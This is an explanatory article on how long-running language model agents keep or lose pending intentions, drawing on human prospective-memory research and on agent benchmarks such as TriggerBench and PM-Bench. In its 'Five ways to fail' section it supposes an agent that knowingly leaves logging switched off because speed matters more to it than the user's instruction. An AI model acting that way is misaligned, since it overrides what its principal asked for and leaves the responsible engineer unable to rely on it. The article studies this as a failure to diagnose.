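# How long-running language model agents keep or lose pending intentions

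## What a pending intention is, and where a language model agent keeps it

Prospective memory is the ability to carry out an intention at the right moment without a reminder, such as posting a letter on the way past the postbox or taking a cake out of the oven in twenty minutes. Psychologists have studied it in people, mostly since 1990. Language model agents now face the same kind of task. An agent is a language model, like those behind ChatGPT or Claude, that a surrounding program runs in a loop so that the model can use software tools, see the results and go on to the next step, sometimes for days. A user may tell the agent to report when a test passes, or to switch a setting back at six o'clock, and the agent then works on something else until the moment comes. Such an instruction is a pending intention until the agent carries it out, someone cancels it or events make it irrelevant. An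 agent can also form a pending intention itself, by planning to come back to something later.

The intended action is often trivial, but forgetting it is sometimes disastrous. *Remembrance of Things Future* (Dismukes, 2010) begins with an experienced airline crew that set the wing flaps for take-off, taxied back for a repair, taxied out again, forgot to reset the flaps, and crashed. The pilots surely knew that the flaps had to be set, and an alarm that should have caught the mistake also failed.

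### Remembering to act and remembering what

Retrospective memory is the recall of past information, usually in answer to a question, which prompts the person to search memory. Dismukes defines prospective memory by its task, in which a person forms an intention to act later and must then "remember to remember" and act at the appropriate time without an explicit prompt.

In a laboratory study of pending intentions, *The influence of negative affective states on the neurophysiological correlates*, Pupillo, Martinovic and colleagues (2026) showed 63 young adults a stream of pictures and had them judge whether each one matched the picture two places earlier. This was the ongoing task, the work that occupies a person while an intention is pending. The participants also had to press the space bar whenever one of six memorised pictures appeared. Those pictures were the cues; a cue is the event,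 time or state that makes an intention due. Before starting, every participant had to pick out all six pictures from among distractors, so a later miss was unlikely to mean that the person had never learnt them.

Dismukes notes that people in experiments like this can usually report afterwards what they were supposed to do and when, even though they failed to do it on some or many occasions. Their prospective memory failed although their retrospective memory was sound. The opposite happens less often, as when someone walks into a room to do something and cannot remember what. *Intraindividual Variability in Inhibition and Prospective Memory in Healthy Older Adults* (Joly-Burra, Van der Linden and Ghisletta, 2018) splits prospective memory into a prospective component (that something has to happen when the cue appears) and a retrospective one (what has to happen), both of which any real task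 needs.

They also distinguish prospective memory from keeping watch. In prospective memory, the intention leaves the focus of attention during the delay, the person gets no explicit prompt to switch tasks, and the deferred action comes up only occasionally, less often than the ongoing work.

The distinction matters for the design of agents because most of their memory systems are retrospective. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (Bei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to share some slides once they are approved. A later discussion of revisions to the slides is highly relevant to that request, so a search of the agent's memory would rightly retrieve the request, but sharing the slides then would be a mistake. The agent should share them when the approval notice arrives, even though nobody repeats the request.

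Psychologists commonly divide the life of an intention into four phases, which Joly-Burra and colleagues list as formation, retention, initiation and execution. Martin, Kliegel and McDaniel, in *The involvement of executive functions in prospective memory performance of adults*, call the third phase "reinstantiation" and assume that formation and execution make the heaviest demands on the mental processes that plan and control behaviour. Dismukes lists three stages, ending with retrieval, while *An investigation into prospective memory in children with developmental dyslexia* describes a final step of evaluation, in which the person registers having done the task so as not to repeat it. That step matters for agents because an agent with no record of having acted may well act twice.

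### How an agent runs

The program around the model is called the harness. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how one works in Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing software. The harness first assembles the context from general instructions, descriptions of the available tools, notes on permissions and the working folder, and the user's message. The context is everything about the job that the model receives at that step. The model then writes either a reply to the user or a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format to run a command or a search. The harness, not the model, executes the call, adds the output to the end of the context and sends the whole text back to the model for the next step. A single user request can set off hundreds of these rounds, which stop when the model writes a message to the user with no tool call in it.

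Codex sends the full history each time because its requests are stateless, so each one has to contain everything the model needs. OpenAI's servers can reuse computation from an earlier request if the new one begins with exactly the same text. This "prompt caching" saves time and money, but the model still receives only the information in the new request.

The history therefore grows at every step, and on long jobs it reaches the fixed limit of the context window, the most text a model can handle in one call. The harness usually deals with this by compaction, which replaces the older history with something shorter. In an early version of Codex, the user typed a command, and the model wrote a summary that replaced the conversation. Codex now compacts automatically once the history passes a set length, and the replacement includes an encrypted item that, according to Bolin, preserves the model's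 "latent understanding" of the earlier conversation. A person cannot read this item to check whether a particular instruction is still there.

### Where an intention can wait

The model does nothing between calls, so it can't track time or review its pending tasks while a three-hour copying job runs. An intention can outlast the step in which it arose only if the harness shows it to the model again, usually as text, or if something outside the model, such as a timer, goes off at the right moment.

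The simplest place for an agent to keep the text of a pending intention is its context. This should give agents an advantage over people, whose intentions drop out of awareness during the delay, because the instruction is part of the agent's input at every step as long as the history is intact. However, being in the input doesn't guarantee that the instruction will affect the output.

An agent can also store text in files. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a folder where Claude, the company's model, can write notes and read them later. The harness warns the model in its instructions that its context might vanish at any moment, along with any progress not recorded in the notes, and tells it to check the folder before doing anything else. The instruction to check the folder is as necessary as the warning, because a note has no effect unless the model reads it.

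Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* separates the context from the session, a permanent log of every event in the job. If the harness crashes, a new one can load the log and resume from the last event. The harness can also recover messages that compaction removed from the context, provided that it stored them, but something has to trigger the retrieval. Without this kind of arrangement, a job that runs over several sessions starts from nothing each time. VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long-running AI agent problem* quotes the company as writing that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before".

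Timers work differently. In Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, a user can ask for a one-time reminder, and the harness will present the model with a prompt when the time comes. Anthropic documents some limits that matter to anyone relying on it:

- The prompt arrives only between turns, so if the agent is busy it waits.
- If the program is closed at the appointed time, a one-time reminder does not come back when the user resumes the session.
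- A reminder for the hour or half hour can arrive up to 90 seconds early, because the harness spreads out requests that would otherwise all reach the servers together.

Other harnesses have similar devices. In the agent program OpenClaw, for example, a scheduled check is an automation job with its own timetable and prompt, according to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*.

Strictly speaking, a timer moves the prospective memory from the model to the harness. If the harness delivers the words "switch logging on now", the model only has to follow a new instruction. Which part keeps the intention doesn't matter to the user as long as one of them does, but it matters to an engineer trying to find out why logging stayed off.

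### A database to move

Suppose a company gives an agent two days to move its customer database to a new server. Dana, an engineer, is responsible for the result. To speed up the copying, the agent has switched off logging (the running record of changes to the data) and created a temporary password for the transfer. It has four things to remember besides the move.

| Cue | Action | Status at the start |
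|---|---|---|
| The test copy passes its checks (an event) | Tell Dana | Pending |
| 18:00 on the first day (a time) | Switch logging back on | Pending |
| The move is finished (the end of the task) | Remove the temporary password | Pending |
| None: the rule applies at every step until Dana confirms (a standing constraint) | Delete nothing | In force |

The intention to message Dana passes through the four phases. It forms when the instruction enters the context. Retention lasts as long as the instruction, or some record of it, can still reach the model. Initiation occurs when the test results arrive and the model's output turns to messaging Dana. Execution is the tool call that sends the message.

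The cue for removing the password is the end of the work, but the loop stops as soon as the model writes a message without a tool call. If the model reports that the move is complete before removing the password, there is no next step in which it could detect the omission, unless a person writes back or a timer fires.

Cue, action and status are also the parts that researchers use when they test agents. Liu and Gabriel (2026), in *PM-Bench*, built a simulated week in which an agent has to run errands at the right times while it chooses among everyday activities. Each errand has a trigger and an action, and it can stay active, reach completion, or undergo cancellation or revision along the way. If *X*ₜ is the set of errands active at step *t*, the errands due at that step are

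*D*ₜ = {τ ∈ *X*ₜ : τ is still valid and its trigger condition holds at step *t*}.

A perfect agent takes exactly the deferred actions in *D*ₜ at every step. Failing to take an action that is due is a miss, and taking a deferred action when it is not due is a false alarm. Under this definition, an intention can be active for days but belong to *D*ₜ for only a moment.

An intention's status needs more than two values. Bei and colleagues distinguish intentions that are pending, ready for action, and acted on, and they point out that acting does not prove the result was achieved. If the agent writes to Dana and the message bounces, the agent has acted, but Dana still hasn't received the message.

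The word "intention" here refers to the function of a record that links a future action to a cue and can affect what the agent does when the cue arrives. This doesn't imply that a model wants anything or holds a purpose in mind as a person does. Whether anything mental accompanies the function is a separate question, and no argument about missed messages depends on the answer.

### Five ways to fail

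Suppose the test copy passes at 3 p.m. and Dana hears nothing. One explanation is that the intention is no longer in the context. In that case, the harness compacted the history at noon into a summary that covered tables and error messages accurately but omitted Dana's request to be told, so the request was missing from the model's input at 3 p.m.

Alternatively, the model may still have had the request but failed to recall it when the cue appeared. The test report came back as one line in a long output, and the model went on to the next table. Liu and Gabriel describe a run in which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had to take several actions prompted by the current scene and one requested on an earlier day. It took the actions prompted by the scene but not the one requested earlier.

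A third possibility is that another goal displaced the intention. For instance, the agent may be behind schedule by six o'clock. In its output, it mentions the instruction to switch logging back on, notes that logging slows the copying, and leaves logging off. The agent kept the instruction and recalled it on cue, but pursued speed instead. When such a preference persists and affects many steps, it becomes goal drift.

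An agent may also act at the wrong time. For example, it might tell Dana that the copy has passed after only the first of several checks, or restore logging at half past seven. Bei and colleagues observed this kind of error in a PM-Bench errand that required a phone call to an insurance desk at a set time. With either of two existing memory systems, A-Mem and T-Mem, the agent retrieved the errand when something related came up and proposed the call too soon.

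The same errand produced the remaining failure, which is carrying out an intention after it has been cancelled or completed. After the simulated user cancelled the call, both systems kept the old intention, and with A-Mem the agent later proposed the call again. People may similarly take a pill twice because they cannot remember whether they have already taken it that day. In the database example, an agent might restart on the second day from notes that still list the message to Dana as outstanding, and send it again. A repeated message does little harm, but a repeated deletion could do a great deal. PM-Bench catches action on cancelled errands better than repetition of finished ones, because it leaves cancelled errands on the menu of possible actions and removes those that the agent has completed.

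Dana cannot tell whether the request was lost from the context, the cue went unanswered or another goal displaced the request, because in each case no message arrives. Most benchmarks do not distinguish these causes either, since they score behaviour. Liu and Gabriel record misses, late actions, false alarms and actions on an outdated version of an errand, and a miss could have any of the three causes. To tell them apart, an investigator needs the exact input that the model received when the cue arrived. If the request is missing from that input, the agent failed to retain it, and a better record outside the model might fix the problem. If the request is there, a better record will probably not help much, and the next step is to check whether the model's output mentions the request at all. Even then, the evidence can be incomplete. Codex passes the model's earlier reasoning back to it in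 encrypted form with a readable summary, and the summary may not contain everything that led to the decision.

### Are prohibitions and goals pending intentions?

"Delete nothing until Dana confirms" is an odd member of the list. It has no moment at which it falls due, and the agent can never carry it out and be done with it. It fails through an action, whereas the usual failure of prospective memory is an omission. By the marks that Joly-Burra and colleagues give, it resembles keeping watch more than prospective memory, since it applies at every step and not just occasionally. One could force it into shape by rewriting it as "whenever a deletion is the next step, check for Dana's confirmation", with the agent's own plan as the cue. This is a fair description of what the agent must do, though it hides the fact that the rule binds whether or not the agent notices that a command deletes something.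 (Many commands do so as a side effect.)

It seems better to call a prohibition a standing constraint rather than a pending intention, but to study the two together anyway. The constraint has to survive compaction just as the message to Dana does, and there is often a true pending intention behind it, in this case to delete the old database once Dana has confirmed. Psychologists have had a similar disagreement about what counts as prospective memory. Dismukes reports that Kvavilashvili and Ellis would restrict the term to explicit, one-off intentions, which leaves out habits and interrupted tasks that a person fails to resume. Dismukes prefers the wider use because people experience all these lapses as forgetting and need protection against all of them. The same practical reason applies to agents, as long as researchers don't count broken prohibitions and missed messages as the same kind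 of error.

An overall goal fails the definition for a different reason. Dismukes separates goals, which concern an outcome that a person may pursue by various means, from prospective memory, which concerns a specific action. Moving the database is a goal in this sense, and while the agent works on it, it is the ongoing task, not something waiting to be done. The distinction is less clear in practice. Bei and colleagues deliberately store objectives without fixing the action in advance, and they leave the cue blank when the user has not supplied one, so that the agent can decide later what would help. A record with neither a cue nor an action is hard to tell from a goal, so it is also hard to say when an agent has missed it. A goal can also become a pending intention when work stops. If the agent halts for the night, "carry on with the move at nine tomorrow" has a cue and an action, and the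 agent can forget it.

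## Event cues, and why an agent that knows an instruction may not act on it

In the database example, Dana's request may be in the model's context when the test report arrives and still not affect the next step. People also fail to act on instructions they know, much more often with some cues than with others. The reasons for this difference help show which instructions an agent is most likely to miss.

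### Focal and non-focal cues

A cue is focal if the ongoing task already leads people to process the features by which they learned to recognise it. *Dual pathways to prospective remembering* (McDaniel, Umanath and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a volunteer who must judge, as fast as possible, whether strings of letters are real words, and also press a special key whenever the word "rake" appears. Judging whether "rake" is a word requires reading it, so the volunteer hardly needs to look out for it. If the volunteer must instead press the key for any word that begins with *r*, the cue is non-focal, because first letters have no bearing on the judgement.

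A person can remember an intention by monitoring for its cue, which takes some attention away from the ongoing task, or through spontaneous retrieval, in which the cue brings the intention to mind when the person is not looking for it. According to McDaniel and Einstein's multiprocess view (2000), people rely on both. Focal cues often bring the intention to mind without monitoring if the person has formed a good association between the cue and the action, while non-focal cues mostly depend on monitoring.

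An influential test of this view is *Multiple processes in prospective memory retrieval* (2005), by Einstein and colleagues. Some participants did the ongoing task more slowly while an intention was pending, which is a sign of monitoring. Participants who didn't slow down remembered the intended action nearly as often. The fifth experiment tested directly for spontaneous retrieval. The results indicated that spontaneous retrieval exists and can support good prospective memory, and that how much people rely on it varies with the task and the individual.

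McDaniel and colleagues describe a harsher test, in which the cue appeared only once, after more than 500 word judgements. By then, people with a focal cue had stopped monitoring for it but still performed well, while those with a non-focal cue had almost stopped monitoring and performed very poorly. In another experiment, the researchers told 82 people that their intention would apply only in a later part of the session, showed them the cue before then, and occasionally stopped them to ask what they were thinking about. Nobody reported thinking about the intention before the first cue, but about 40% did after it.

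In *Retrieval in prospective memory*, Anderson and McDaniel contrast the multiprocess view with a rival explanation, that people may delay their responses long enough for the intention to surface. Focal cues produce better performance whichever explanation is correct.

### How TriggerBench works

*TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures the difference between recalling a fact when asked and acting on it unprompted in language models. Its tasks, which fall into five categories, are dialogues in which a user mentions a fact, talks about other things for a while, and then makes a harmless-looking remark that makes the fact newly important. The model should respond to that remark, the cue, with a reminder or warning.

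| Category | Early fact | Cue |
|---|---|---|
| State tracking | The user will share a screen in a client meeting | The user's part is over, and the user is about to open a banking site |
| Temporal grounding | At 13:30, cell samples need to go into the centrifuge in 45 minutes | At 14:08, the user leaves for lunch |
| Logical adherence | No takeaway order over $50 for two weeks | The user asks for an $85 sushi platter |
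| Attention recovery | The user breaks off a staff review to help a cousin with a maths problem | The cousin now understands the problem |
| Safe coding | A developer disables an administrator check while debugging | The developer asks to release the software |

Zhang and colleagues wrote 82 outlines by hand, used a language model to produce more, and kept 488 after discarding 35 flawed ones. Each outline became a dialogue, with an average length of about 2,500 tokens (words or parts of words). They made an overloaded version of every dialogue by adding an unrelated request to the cue. For instance, the user who is about to open the banking site also asks how long a rent payment takes to clear. For three of the categories they also made a negative version, in which the danger has passed and the model should give no reminder. In the screen-sharing case, the client points out that the screen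 is still visible and the user stops sharing. This gave 1,265 tasks, of which 488 were plain, 488 overloaded and 289 negative.

An item was kept only if OpenAI's GPT-4.1 responded correctly when it saw just the fact and the cue, and missed the reminder when it saw the cue alone. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, graded the replies. On a sample of 104, it agreed with one human annotator 94% of the time and with another 93% of the time.

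The users in these dialogues mostly don't ask for a reminder, so the model may not have a pending intention that it could forget. The closest thing to one is the general instruction, included with every dialogue, to watch for objects left behind, approaching commitments, rules about to be broken and unfinished tasks, with the note that a reminder "is better than letting the user forget". (The coding tasks have a shorter instruction to raise likely problems at the right moment.) The model therefore has one broad deferred instruction and must work out what the cue is in each case. Dana's request to hear when the test copy passes is easier in that respect because it specifies both the cue and the action.

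The table gives the percentage of correct responses for dialogues of ordinary length. Qwen3 is a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Gemma 3 is a family from Google.

| Model | Plain cue | Cue plus another request | No reminder needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 50 | 13 | 72 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 69 | 36 | 70 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 93 | 64 | 63 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76 | 69 | 64 |
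| GPT-4o | 63 | 22 | 83 |
| GPT-4.1 | 73 | 37 | 77 |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 90 | 65 | 43 |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 98 | 92 | 44 |

### Answering a question and acting without one

For 440 of the outlines, Zhang and colleagues wrote a question about the early fact, such as where the user had put a laptop charger, and added it to the end of the same dialogue. They then lengthened the dialogues in stages, up to 100,000 tokens, by inserting unrelated material before the cue. GPT-4o answered at least 98% of the questions correctly at every length, but the rate at which it gave reminders unprompted fell from over 90% to under 40% as the dialogues grew longer.

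So the model still had the fact in its context and could use it when a question pointed to it, but failed to recall it on cue.

The figure of over 90% needs some care, however, because it comes from dialogues with nothing between the fact and the cue, and the screening with GPT-4.1 had already removed items that were hard in that condition. In the ordinary dialogues, GPT-4o scored only 63%. Roughly half of the decline had therefore happened within 2,500 tokens, after only a few pages of talk about something else. GPT-4o handles that length easily, so a shortage of room in the context is an unlikely explanation.

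GPT-4o also dates from 2024, and the newest model tested, GPT-5.2 with high reasoning, did much better. It gave 93% of the reminders in dialogues of about 40,000 tokens, down from 98%. But reasoning before replying doesn't always prevent this decline. Qwen3-235B Thinking, which also reasons first, fell from 96% to 44% as the dialogues grew to 100,000 tokens.

Zhang and colleagues scripted the assistant's side of the earlier dialogue in their main tests. When they instead let GPT-4o write its own reply to the early fact, it consistently gave more reminders later. They compare this to the generation effect in psychology, in which people remember material better if they have produced it themselves. A simpler possibility is that the context now contained a second mention of the fact, perhaps with its consequences spelled out. If so, an agent might handle Dana's request better by restating, in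 its first reply to her, what it would do and when.

### What an explicit request changes

Zhang and colleagues tested how much an explicit request from the user helps by adding one to the early fact and changing nothing else in the dialogue. A typical request was "please give me a heads-up" if the user seemed to have forgotten. They deliberately avoided hinting at the cue, so the request couldn't help simply by sharing words with it.

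With GPT-4.1, success rose from 57.4% to 100% on state tracking and from 59% to 81% on temporal grounding. Logical adherence had little room to improve, since the model already succeeded 96% of the time. At 40,000 tokens, the request raised success on state tracking from 31.5% to 80.6%.

This is the paper's most useful result for anyone who gives instructions to an agent, and it changes how to read the main scores. Many of the misses on state tracking must have been failures to infer that a passing remark called for any later action. That is a weakness in an assistant, but it is not quite forgetting, and it should affect Dana less because she asked outright. Her request could still be missed, though. Even with an explicit request, GPT-4.1 missed about a fifth of the state-tracking reminders in the long dialogues, and two-fifths in the ordinary ones when the user asked for something else at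 the same time. Explicit requests also led to slightly more unneeded reminders, with correct silence falling from 82% to 73% in the negative versions of the state-tracking tasks.

### When the cue arrives with other work

The overloaded tasks keep the original cue word for word and add another request, so any drop in performance must come from that request. GPT-4o's success rate fell from 63% to 22%. Its largest losses, up to 73 points, were in attention recovery, where a user finishes helping the cousin and immediately asks for something new.

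People show a partly similar effect. *The effect of stress on prospective memory in robotic command and control* describes two experiments in which Harrison and colleagues encouraged participants to rely on spontaneous retrieval and then gave them a second task. A moderately demanding task did not impair retrieval, but generating random numbers, which is very demanding, did. In a language model, however, even a request for a pasta recipe, which does not seem demanding, can disrupt retrieval.

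The added request may change what counts as a good reply rather than block retrieval. The first rule in TriggerBench's general instructions is to answer the user's question directly and concisely. A reply that gives only the recipe follows that rule, but a remark such as "I've arrived" contains no question, so the agent has more room to give a reminder.

A further experiment partly supports this reading. On a sample of 260 tasks, Zhang and colleagues told GPT-4o to be "hyper-vigilant" and not to worry about being annoying. Its success rate on the overloaded tasks rose from 19% to 65%. The dialogues were the same, so in many cases the model could connect the cue with the fact but, under the usual instructions, either didn't do so or didn't mention it. The stronger wording may have prompted a search of the earlier dialogue, much as monitoring does in people, or made an unrequested reminder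 more acceptable, and the scores don't distinguish between these explanations.

Agents often encounter overloaded cues. The report that clears Dana's test copy may also list two tables that failed to load. Both need an immediate response, and Dana's message does not help to fix either of them.

### Reminders that nobody needs

GPT-5.2 scored 98% on plain cues, but with the same settings it was right in only 44% of the negative tasks, giving an unnecessary reminder in more than half of them. More reasoning raised its success on overloaded cues from 65% to 92% but hardly changed how often it correctly stayed silent.

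The overall score partly hides this weakness. A model that gave the expected reminder in every dialogue, needed or not, would pass all 976 positive tasks and fail all 289 negative ones, scoring 77% overall. Only GPT-5.2 with medium or high reasoning scored higher, at 82% and 83%.

People make the same sort of mistake. McDaniel and colleagues report that participants who know a prospective memory task is over may still slow down when the old cue appears, and sometimes perform the old action. In a model, general instructions to prefer reminding may contribute as much to the mistake as any lingering association.

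Changing the instructions reduced one kind of error but increased another. The hyper-vigilant wording raised GPT-4o's success on plain cues from 60% to 88% but cut its correct silence from 88% to 53%. When Zhang and colleagues warned GPT-5.2 that false alarms would bring heavy penalties, its correct silence rose from 42% to 55%, but its success on overloaded cues fell from 92% to 57%.

A standard measure from signal detection theory shows what happened. It compares the rate of correct reminders, *H*, with the rate of unnecessary ones, *F*:

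*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

where *z* converts a proportion into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. A higher *d*′ means that the model is better at telling the two situations apart, however willing it is to speak up. For GPT-4o, *d*′ went from about 1.4 to 1.3 under the hyper-vigilant instructions. For GPT-5.2 on plain cues, it went from about 2.1 to 1.8 under the warning. These are rough values, because only three categories have negative tasks, but neither instruction seems to have improved the models' discrimination.

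A different design may reduce both kinds of error. Bei and colleagues built a system that retrieves a pending intention and then separately judges whether the latest observation makes it due. On PM-Bench, the simulated week of errands, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 took 43% of due actions without a memory system and 70% with this one, while its false-alarm rate fell from 22.5% to 10%. The system also keeps a record of intentions, so the improvement can't be attributed to the separate judgement alone.

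PM-Bench offers results for OpenAI models newer than GPT-5.2 as well. Liu and Gabriel combine misses and false alarms in one score,

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of due actions that the agent took, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses. GPT-5.4 reached 79.1% at best, in a setup that let it switch on periodic prompts to check for cues. GPT-5.3-Codex reached 78.9% without any such help. The errands include time cues and conditions that the agent has to look up, so nobody should compare these figures directly with TriggerBench's, but they suggest that acting on cue was still difficult for newer models.

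### Why shared words matter

When the cue repeats words from the earlier fact, the model has an easier job. The reason lies in attention, the mechanism by which a language model brings earlier text to bear on the current position. The model computes a query vector *q* for the current position and a key vector *k*ᵢ for each earlier position *i*, and then gives that earlier position the weight

*w*ᵢ = exp(*q*·*k*ᵢ/√*d*) / Σⱼ exp(*q*·*k*ⱼ/√*d*),

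where *d* is the length of the vectors. The higher the weight, the more that position contributes to the result. Training shapes these vectors, so they can match on meaning as well as on spelling, but a repeated word is an easy match. The question "Where is the cello?" contains one. "I've arrived" does not, and the model has to connect it with a cello in the boot of a taxi by way of what passengers tend to forget.

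Zhang and colleagues counted the words that each fact shared with its cue, leaving out very common and very short ones. In the state tracking, temporal grounding and attention recovery categories, at least 94% of the pairs shared none. In logical adherence, only 5% shared none, because a cue that tests a rule about takeaway orders, for example, mentions a takeaway order. GPT-4o's success rate in logical adherence stayed near 90% even at 100,000 tokens, but fell sharply in the other categories.

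That fits the explanation, but it doesn't isolate the effect of shared words. A rule such as "I must not place any order over $50" might also work better because it is phrased as an instruction, whereas "the cello is in the boot" isn't. Attention recovery is harder to explain by shared words, because its facts and cues have almost none in common, yet GPT-4.1 succeeded on 96% of the plain tasks. The interruption probably connects them. The user says something like "I'll get back to it once we're done helping him" about the maths problem, and the cue mentions the maths problem again. The count compared the cue with the original task, so it apparently missed this link. A cleaner test would pair one fact with two cues of the same meaning, only one of which repeats its words.

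The effect is easier to demonstrate in agents that search a stored history instead of giving all of it to the model. In a common arrangement, the harness turns each stored message into a vector and retrieves the ones with the highest cosine similarity to the latest message,

cos(*u*, *v*) = *u*·*v* / (|*u*| |*v*|).

The model cannot use an earlier fact if it isn't among the retrieved messages. In one dialogue, a user mentioned that an anniversary toast was at exactly 4:45 p.m., went back to discussing how to organise photographs, and at 4:35 asked for the time. The search returned six messages about photography, and the model gave the time without mentioning the toast.

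On the plain tasks, this search found the relevant fact 72% of the time for state tracking and 57% for temporal grounding. With another request attached to the cue, the rates dropped to 24% and 15%. Six messages picked at random from dialogues of that length would have included the fact more than a third of the time, so the search did worse than chance. The extra request had presumably made the cue resemble the wrong parts of the conversation. Over the whole benchmark, GPT-4.1 scored 52% with the search and 60% with the full dialogue. One memory system scored 62% by keeping a short list of important facts permanently in the context.

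This partly resembles focality. In both cases, retrieval is more likely when the processing of the cue overlaps with the processing of the original instruction, and an effective cue can make deliberate checking unnecessary. But a non-focal cue fails because the ongoing task directs processing to other features, even though the person has learned exactly what to look for and has it in plain view. In TriggerBench, the early fact often doesn't describe the cue at all. The categories differ in how closely the cue resembles the fact, not in what the ongoing task requires the model to do with the cue.

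A proper test of focality in agents would keep Dana's request and the test report the same and change only the agent's reason for reading the report. In one condition, the agent would read it to decide whether the copy was sound, which depends on the same result as the message Dana requested. In the other, it would read it only to count the tables. If the agent failed to send the message more often when counting, focality would describe the result well. TriggerBench's overloaded tasks come closest to this test, since they change what the model has to do when the cue arrives, but they also add text.

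### A maths problem between the fact and the cue

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether hard thinking between the early fact and the cue makes a reminder less likely. They combined each of 100 plain tasks, 20 from each category, with all 30 problems from the 2025 AIME, an American school mathematics competition. In each of the resulting 3,000 runs, Qwen3-235B Thinking received the early fact, solved a problem and then received the cue. The researchers kept the model's full written reasoning in the context when they gave the cue.

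The model gave fewer reminders when it reasoned for longer. It gave around 76% of them on problems that took about 3,000 tokens and around 40% on problems that took about 50,000. Across the 30 problems, the correlation between the share of reminders given and the logarithm of average reasoning length was −0.91.

Reasoning length didn't seem to be the only factor. Among runs with 30,000 to 50,000 tokens of reasoning, the model gave the reminder in 47.1% of the 272 runs where it had solved the problem and in 37.8% of the 143 where it had not. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reminders can measure "spare reasoning capacity", which a model uses up when it struggles.

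The evidence for this is weak. If the 415 runs were independent, the 9.3-point gap would be about 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. But the runs reuse the same problems and dialogues, so the true uncertainty is probably greater. The band is also wide enough that length could account for some of the difference, if failed attempts tended to be nearer 50,000 tokens and successful ones nearer 30,000.

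It is also unclear what the spare capacity would be. A person who has struggled with a problem for an hour may be tired, but the model starts a new calculation when the cue arrives, carrying over the text and no fatigue. A failed attempt may leave text that interferes more, such as abandoned approaches and a problem that still needs work. That would reduce the number of reminders without any capacity running out.

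The results by category support the same conclusion. In logical adherence, where the cue usually repeats words from the rule, the model gave 99% of the reminders after solving a problem and 93% after failing to solve one. In temporal grounding, where the cue almost never repeats those words, it gave 28% and 11%. A general shortage of capacity should have hurt logical adherence more, unless those tasks need hardly any capacity.

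Deleting the reasoning before the cue arrives would directly test whether that text blocks the reminders. If the reminders came back, a harness could remove the text. Replacing a failed attempt with a successful one of the same length, for the same problem, would show whether the struggle itself affects the reminders.

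## Time cues and conditions the agent has to check

The test report appears in the agent's context even if the agent isn't looking for it, because it is the output of a command the agent ran. But nothing in the context changes at 18:00 unless some other text happens to carry a timestamp, so the agent has to check the time before it can switch logging back on. The agent has to check many other conditions too. If Dana records her confirmation in a ticketing system and doesn't write to the agent, the agent will learn of it only by opening the ticket.

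### Why people find times harder than events

Psychologists distinguish event-based prospective memory, in which the cue is something in the surroundings, from time-based prospective memory, in which the cue is a clock time or the end of an interval. With a time cue, a person has to remember to check the clock. In *Aging and Prospective Memory* (1995), Einstein, McDaniel and colleagues found that older adults were worse than younger ones at pressing a key at set times during another task, but did about as well when the cue was a particular word. They attributed the difference to time cues depending more on retrieval that people start themselves, which becomes harder with age.

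In *Don't Forget to Take the Cupcakes out of the Oven* (1985), Ceci and Bronfenbrenner had children aged 10 and 14 wait half an hour before taking cupcakes out of the oven, and let them play a video game in the meantime. At home, the children tended to check the clock in a typical pattern, often in the first few minutes, then rarely, and then often again towards the end. The early checks may have helped them calibrate their sense of time, so that they could ignore the clock for a while.

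*Looking for cues over time* (Laera, Del Missier and colleagues, 2025) compared time cues with event cues directly. In the first experiment, 94 young adults judged whether strings of letters were French words. In one block, they also had to press a key every two minutes, and they could call up a clock whenever they liked. In another, they had to press the key when a string contained a certain syllable, which also happened every two minutes. They responded correctly to 84% of the syllable cues but only 60% of the time cues, even though the syllable was non-focal, which makes it one of the harder event cues.

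The 60% counts only responses within three seconds of the target time. The paper's table of averages gives 99% and 96% for the two groups of participants on the same task. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but if the higher figures reflect a wider window, almost everyone remembered to press the key and many were just a few seconds out. For some jobs, such as turning logging back on at 18:00, an error of a few seconds wouldn't matter.

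Participants looked at the clock about 0.75 times in the first 30 seconds of each two-minute wait and about 3.4 times in the last 30. Checking more often as the target time approaches is efficient. Suppose someone has to act at 18:00, starts at 9:00, and looks at the clock each time half of the remaining time has passed, at 13:30, 15:45, just before 17:00 and so on. Nine looks get them within about a minute of the target, whereas looking every minute would take 540.

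The method works only if the person knows when the moment will come. In a third block, Laera and colleagues let participants check the probability that the next syllable would appear soon. They checked at a steady rate, roughly once or twice every 30 seconds, even when the probability rose predictably as the cue approached. The information still helped, and they caught 91% of the syllables.

### What an agent can know about time

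People who lose track of time usually still have a rough sense of how late it is. According to *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025), a language model has to estimate the time from text instead. When a new input arrives, the model can estimate how long it was idle only from the length of the text or from explicit mentions of time. While it writes, it could in principle judge the time from the number of tokens it has produced. Neither method would help much when an agent is waiting for a database to be copied, because a three-hour job may return a single line.

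An agent also can't act while it waits for a long command to finish. If copying starts at 17:30 and the harness waits until it finishes at 19:15, the agent has no step at 18:00 in which to check the time. It would have to foresee the problem at 17:30 and either run the command in the background or set a timer to start the 18:00 job.

An agent may fail to consider timestamps even when it has them. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) describes a test that timestamps every message in a dialogue and varies only the gap before the user's last question. The gap should affect whether the agent uses a tool again. For example, it may be able to reuse a share price it looked up a minute ago, but not one from last week. *ChronoState* (2026) summarises the failures in this line of research as relying too much on stale context and repeating tool calls unnecessarily.

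### Knowing the date and keeping to the old plan

Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, examined how agents use the current time after looking it up. In one of their dialogues, a user books a medical check-up for 6 May, and the stored notes explain how to prepare for it. The user returns on 5 June and asks how to plan the evening. By then the preparations are pointless, and nothing on record shows whether the user went to the appointment. The researchers wrote a set of these dialogues in Chinese and changed only the date of the user's return and how the agent could learn it.

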